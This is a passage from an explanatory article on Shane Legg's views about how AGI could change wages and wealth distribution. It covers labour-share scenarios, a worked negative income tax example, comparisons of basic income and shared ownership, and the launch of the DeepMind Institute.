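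They also expect that, in practice, regulation, limits on capacity, long-term contracts and competition between AI providers will stop a single firm from taking over. In the model, a rival could always offer to replace even a giant firm, so the firm only breaks even and customers receive the gains through lower prices. A real company that supplied most of a market might face no such rival. It could then keep its prices high, and much of the gain would go to its owners.

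## How would the wealth be shared, and what does Legg want done now?

Legg expects AGI to make society much richer, but he does not assume that everyone will benefit. Most working-age adults get their share of what the economy produces by selling their labour. Legg told Fry that this exchange "may not work the same anymore", and that society may need another way to distribute wealth.

### A golden age, on one condition

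Legg bases his optimism on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when learning to harness energy for mechanical work made society much wealthier. He thinks people can now harness data, algorithms and computing power for cognitive work. In the interview that StationLM transcribed, he said machines could greatly increase production, advance science and free people from work that is not much fun. He counts new technologies and medicines as wealth, along with ordinary goods and services.

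Legg is not worried about a shortage of goods, because "the pie should get much bigger". He said this could be "a real golden age", but only if society can turn what the machines do into flourishing for people. When Fry asked whether people with nothing left to offer the economy would be left behind, Legg predicted a massive transformation and said far more thought should go into how a post-AGI economy would work.

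In that interview, Legg proposed no system for sharing the wealth. He also said he could not describe a flourishing society on his own, because the question involves philosophy, economics, psychology and ethics.

The Industrial Revolution is better evidence that AGI would increase total wealth than that everyone would share in it. When engines replaced muscle power, people could move into jobs that required more thinking. If AI can do the thinking too, it is less clear what jobs they would move into. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a related political argument that industrialisation made it easier for workers to organise and strike, because it brought them together in cities and gave employers a reason to want them literate. People whose labour was worth little would lose that leverage.

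### What share do workers get now?

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the United States it has been drifting down since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, so a low share does not show that AI is replacing workers. The share falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, whatever the reason.

Korinek and colleagues put the US labour share at 60% today. In their extreme scenario it falls to 45% by 2030, while economic growth rises to 15% a year. The economy would have to grow by a third to keep total pay the same, which takes about two years at that rate. Workers as a group could therefore end up earning more, even with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed and many people earning no wages at all.

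### Policies from Legg's colleagues

The most detailed proposals from Google DeepMind come from Legg's colleagues Julian Jacobs, an economist at the company, and Alex Imas, who co-wrote the wage model with Legg. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing disruption from AI. The essay dates from July, and the DeepMind Institute included it in its first collection in September.

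Jacobs and Imas assess the policies on four criteria:

- **Agency and democratic empowerment:** how much say people keep over their lives and their society.
- **Welfare and resilience:** how well a policy protects living standards when the economy changes.
- **Durability across scenarios:** whether it would still work if AI's effects were much milder or more severe than expected.
- **Feasibility and implementation:** whether a government could actually introduce and run it.

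They conclude that society has the capacity and tools to shape its economic path, though some policies are more feasible than others. The criteria can conflict. Unemployment insurance, for example, is highly feasible because many countries already have it, but it is designed for people who will soon find another job, so it would be much less useful if jobs became permanently scarce.

A longer Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures. Its scenarios range from mild disruption, in which people need time to change jobs, to a theoretical endpoint where the economy no longer needs human labour. The researchers compared the measures using an automated evaluation with multiple agents. No country has tried any of them in an economy with AGI, so the results are closer to structured judgement than to evidence of what works.

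The researchers favour a phased, "least regret" strategy, meaning one that society would be glad to have chosen in most of the scenarios. They would build it around a **negative income tax** and support it with targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people who earn less than a certain amount receive money from the tax system instead of paying into it. Suppose the government guarantees everyone $20,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned:

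| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

If the pay of someone earning $30,000 fell by 30%, to $21,000, their negative income tax payment would rise from $5,000 to $9,500, so they would lose $4,500 instead of $9,000. This matters because Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, and ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't help people who keep their jobs on lower pay. A negative income tax would also need little extra money if AI had only a small effect.

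If the payment shrank by only 25 cents for each dollar earned, people would gain more from working. But payments would continue up to earnings of $80,000, so the policy would cost more.

The cost would be highest in the scenario that most worries Legg. If none of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States had any income of their own, guaranteeing each of them $20,000 a year would cost $5.4 trillion annually. That is about a sixth of the country's current output, or a twelfth if AI had doubled output. With no wages to tax, the government would have to tax profits, wealth or consumption, and the owners of AI companies might be powerful enough to resist.

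### Income or ownership?

A negative income tax gives people money but no control over the machines that produce it. Trammell and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, think this control is the main difference between proposals for sharing wealth after AGI. They set aside how the state would raise the money and compare ways it could distribute it.

| Proposal | What people get | Control over capital |
|---|---|---|
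| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Only through voting for governments that tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | People vote as shareholders themselves |

Trammell and Ho also mention universal basic services, in which the state provides necessities such as food and housing for free. In their most extreme example, each citizen would own equipment with a "kill switch" and could shut it down, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. They use this idea to illustrate the principle, and warn that a badly designed version would be very dangerous.

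People favour ownership because they fear a government might stop paying citizens it no longer needs as workers. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly, and that support could continue. But today's pensioners live among voters who work and expect to retire themselves, so an economy in which hardly anyone works would test that support much more severely.

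People can use cash as they choose, including to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might still hand out capital instead: people may save too little, concentrated ownership could give the wealthy too much political power, and a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than individuals can.

Ownership could also help countries without a leading AI company. A government can tax and regulate only the firms that do business in its territory, but a shareholder receives dividends wherever the firm operates. Legg told Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, that science is "an international thing" and that a breakthrough in any country is an advance by a global community. A new medicine may spread across borders in this way, but the profits from it may not, and national tax systems are poorly suited to sharing them.

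Other AI companies have not settled how to share the wealth either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes starting with expanded unemployment insurance in a less severe scenario. For unprecedented unemployment, it lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity, but the company admits it is less certain about the right answers there.

Voters may prefer more familiar measures. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey on 79 economic policies. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy, and more supported than opposed 61 of them. Job training and other labour-market policies did significantly better than taxes, income support or shared ownership. Respondents could not answer "undecided". CSAIP also has a stake in the subject, because it develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. The preference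 for training is still a problem for anyone who accepts Legg's long-term forecast, because training helps only if there are jobs to train for.

### "Every faculty and every department"

Legg wants many more people to work on these questions now. He asked for this in his talk to the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities. He asked for every faculty and department to take AGI seriously, and named education, law, engineering, mathematics, economics, finance and medicine.

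Legg reasoned that almost every university department studies something that depends on human intelligence. If machine intelligence becomes cheap and abundant, each field has to reconsider how it does things, along with the opportunities and risks. A legal scholar is better placed than an AI researcher to see what would happen to courts if anyone could file a competent lawsuit for almost nothing.

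Legg's timeline leaves universities little time. A student starting a three-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2029, after the date by which Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance. But he did not tell Fry what the departments should produce or who should act on it.

Fry asked Legg whether he felt like the experts who warned about the pandemic in March 2020, when people were still going to pubs and football matches. "It does feel a bit like that," he replied. He thinks people's disbelief is understandable, because most predictions of enormous change come to nothing and can usually be ignored. He makes an exception for changes driven by something fundamental, and he counts AI as one.

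The comparison makes the timing sound more certain than it is. Epidemiologists in March 2020 could count infections and knew roughly how many would lead to hospital admission a few weeks later. Nobody has a similar rule for converting benchmark scores into lost jobs, and Legg does not expect the largest disruptions in the next few years.

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) offers better support for preparing. It reports on 26 tabletop games that the research organisation RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which participants from government, business and civil society had to respond to crises caused by AGI. In nearly every game, participants warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The organisers had written the crises into the scenarios, so the games do not show how likely such a crisis is, but they do suggest that governments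 lack the tools to deal with one.

### Does the public understand AI better than specialists?

Legg told Fry that many members of the public are "ahead of the experts". When he talks to people outside technology, some ask whether AI already has human intelligence, since it speaks more languages than they do and can explain their tax returns. He finds that specialists like to think their own field is too deep for AI to affect. They often judge AI by something they tried a year ago and overlook how quickly it is improving.

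Legg was describing his own conversations, which are a small and unrepresentative sample. He says minimal AGI has not arrived, so by his own definition the people who think AI already has human intelligence are also wrong. They may be ahead of others in taking AI seriously without judging its abilities correctly.

Surveys of the public are only a partial check. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers fit a scenario in which GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030. The typical American therefore expects AI to noticeably affect office work, but far less than in Legg's example of a company that goes from 100 software engineers to 20.

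That survey covered US adults in general, not specialists in fields such as law or medicine, and the one that CSAIP describes measured support for policies, not understanding of AI, so neither shows whether Legg is right. His request to the universities does not depend on the answer, because departments would have good reason to study AGI even if their staff understood it as well as anyone.

### The DeepMind Institute

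Google DeepMind began expanding its own work on these questions before the institute opened. In January 2026, the company was hiring a Chief AGI Economist, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026), and called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" issues in a post-AGI world.

The DeepMind Institute followed on 16 September. It aims to publish essays by researchers inside and outside Google and make complex academic work accessible to the public. In their launch essay, Legg and his fellow directors, Hassabis and Manyika, wrote that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to respond to AGI. "Principles for a new utopianism" by Stephen Cave, one of the first essays, takes up the question Legg left open with Fry. Cave argues that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI and should learn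 from the turmoil of the twentieth century when deciding.

One objection is that a company building AGI has an interest in how people think about AGI's effects. Discussing how to share the wealth can make AGI's arrival seem settled and leave governments to deal with the consequences. It can also distract from whether companies should build AGI at all, or how much power they should have.

The DeepMind Institute states in a disclaimer that contributors speak for themselves and that their essays do not set out Google's position. The directors add that contributors will not always agree and will probably change their minds. The disclaimer makes contributors responsible for their own opinions, but the editors still choose the subjects and the writers. People from Google or Google DeepMind wrote at least four of the first five pieces.

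Some of those pieces nevertheless discuss restrictions on companies like Google. Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*, reports that the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan discuss limits on how much computation a model can do without leaving readable reasoning. Hassabis proposes a US-led body to test frontier models. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a legal requirement. He says a serious enough situation might justify a coordinated slowdown. Publishing outside critics who want Google to pay much higher taxes or stop building AGI would be stronger evidence of the institute's independence.

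Legg has been more cautious than Hassabis about supporting a slowdown. He called Amodei's proposal for slower releases "worth considering" and, Constantin reports, told the Financial Times that it was "interesting directionally", which is not an endorsement. His concern was safety, but slower releases would also give universities and governments more time for the preparation he wants. A company that slowed down alone might fall behind, and Legg told Fry in 2025 that global competition might make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence.
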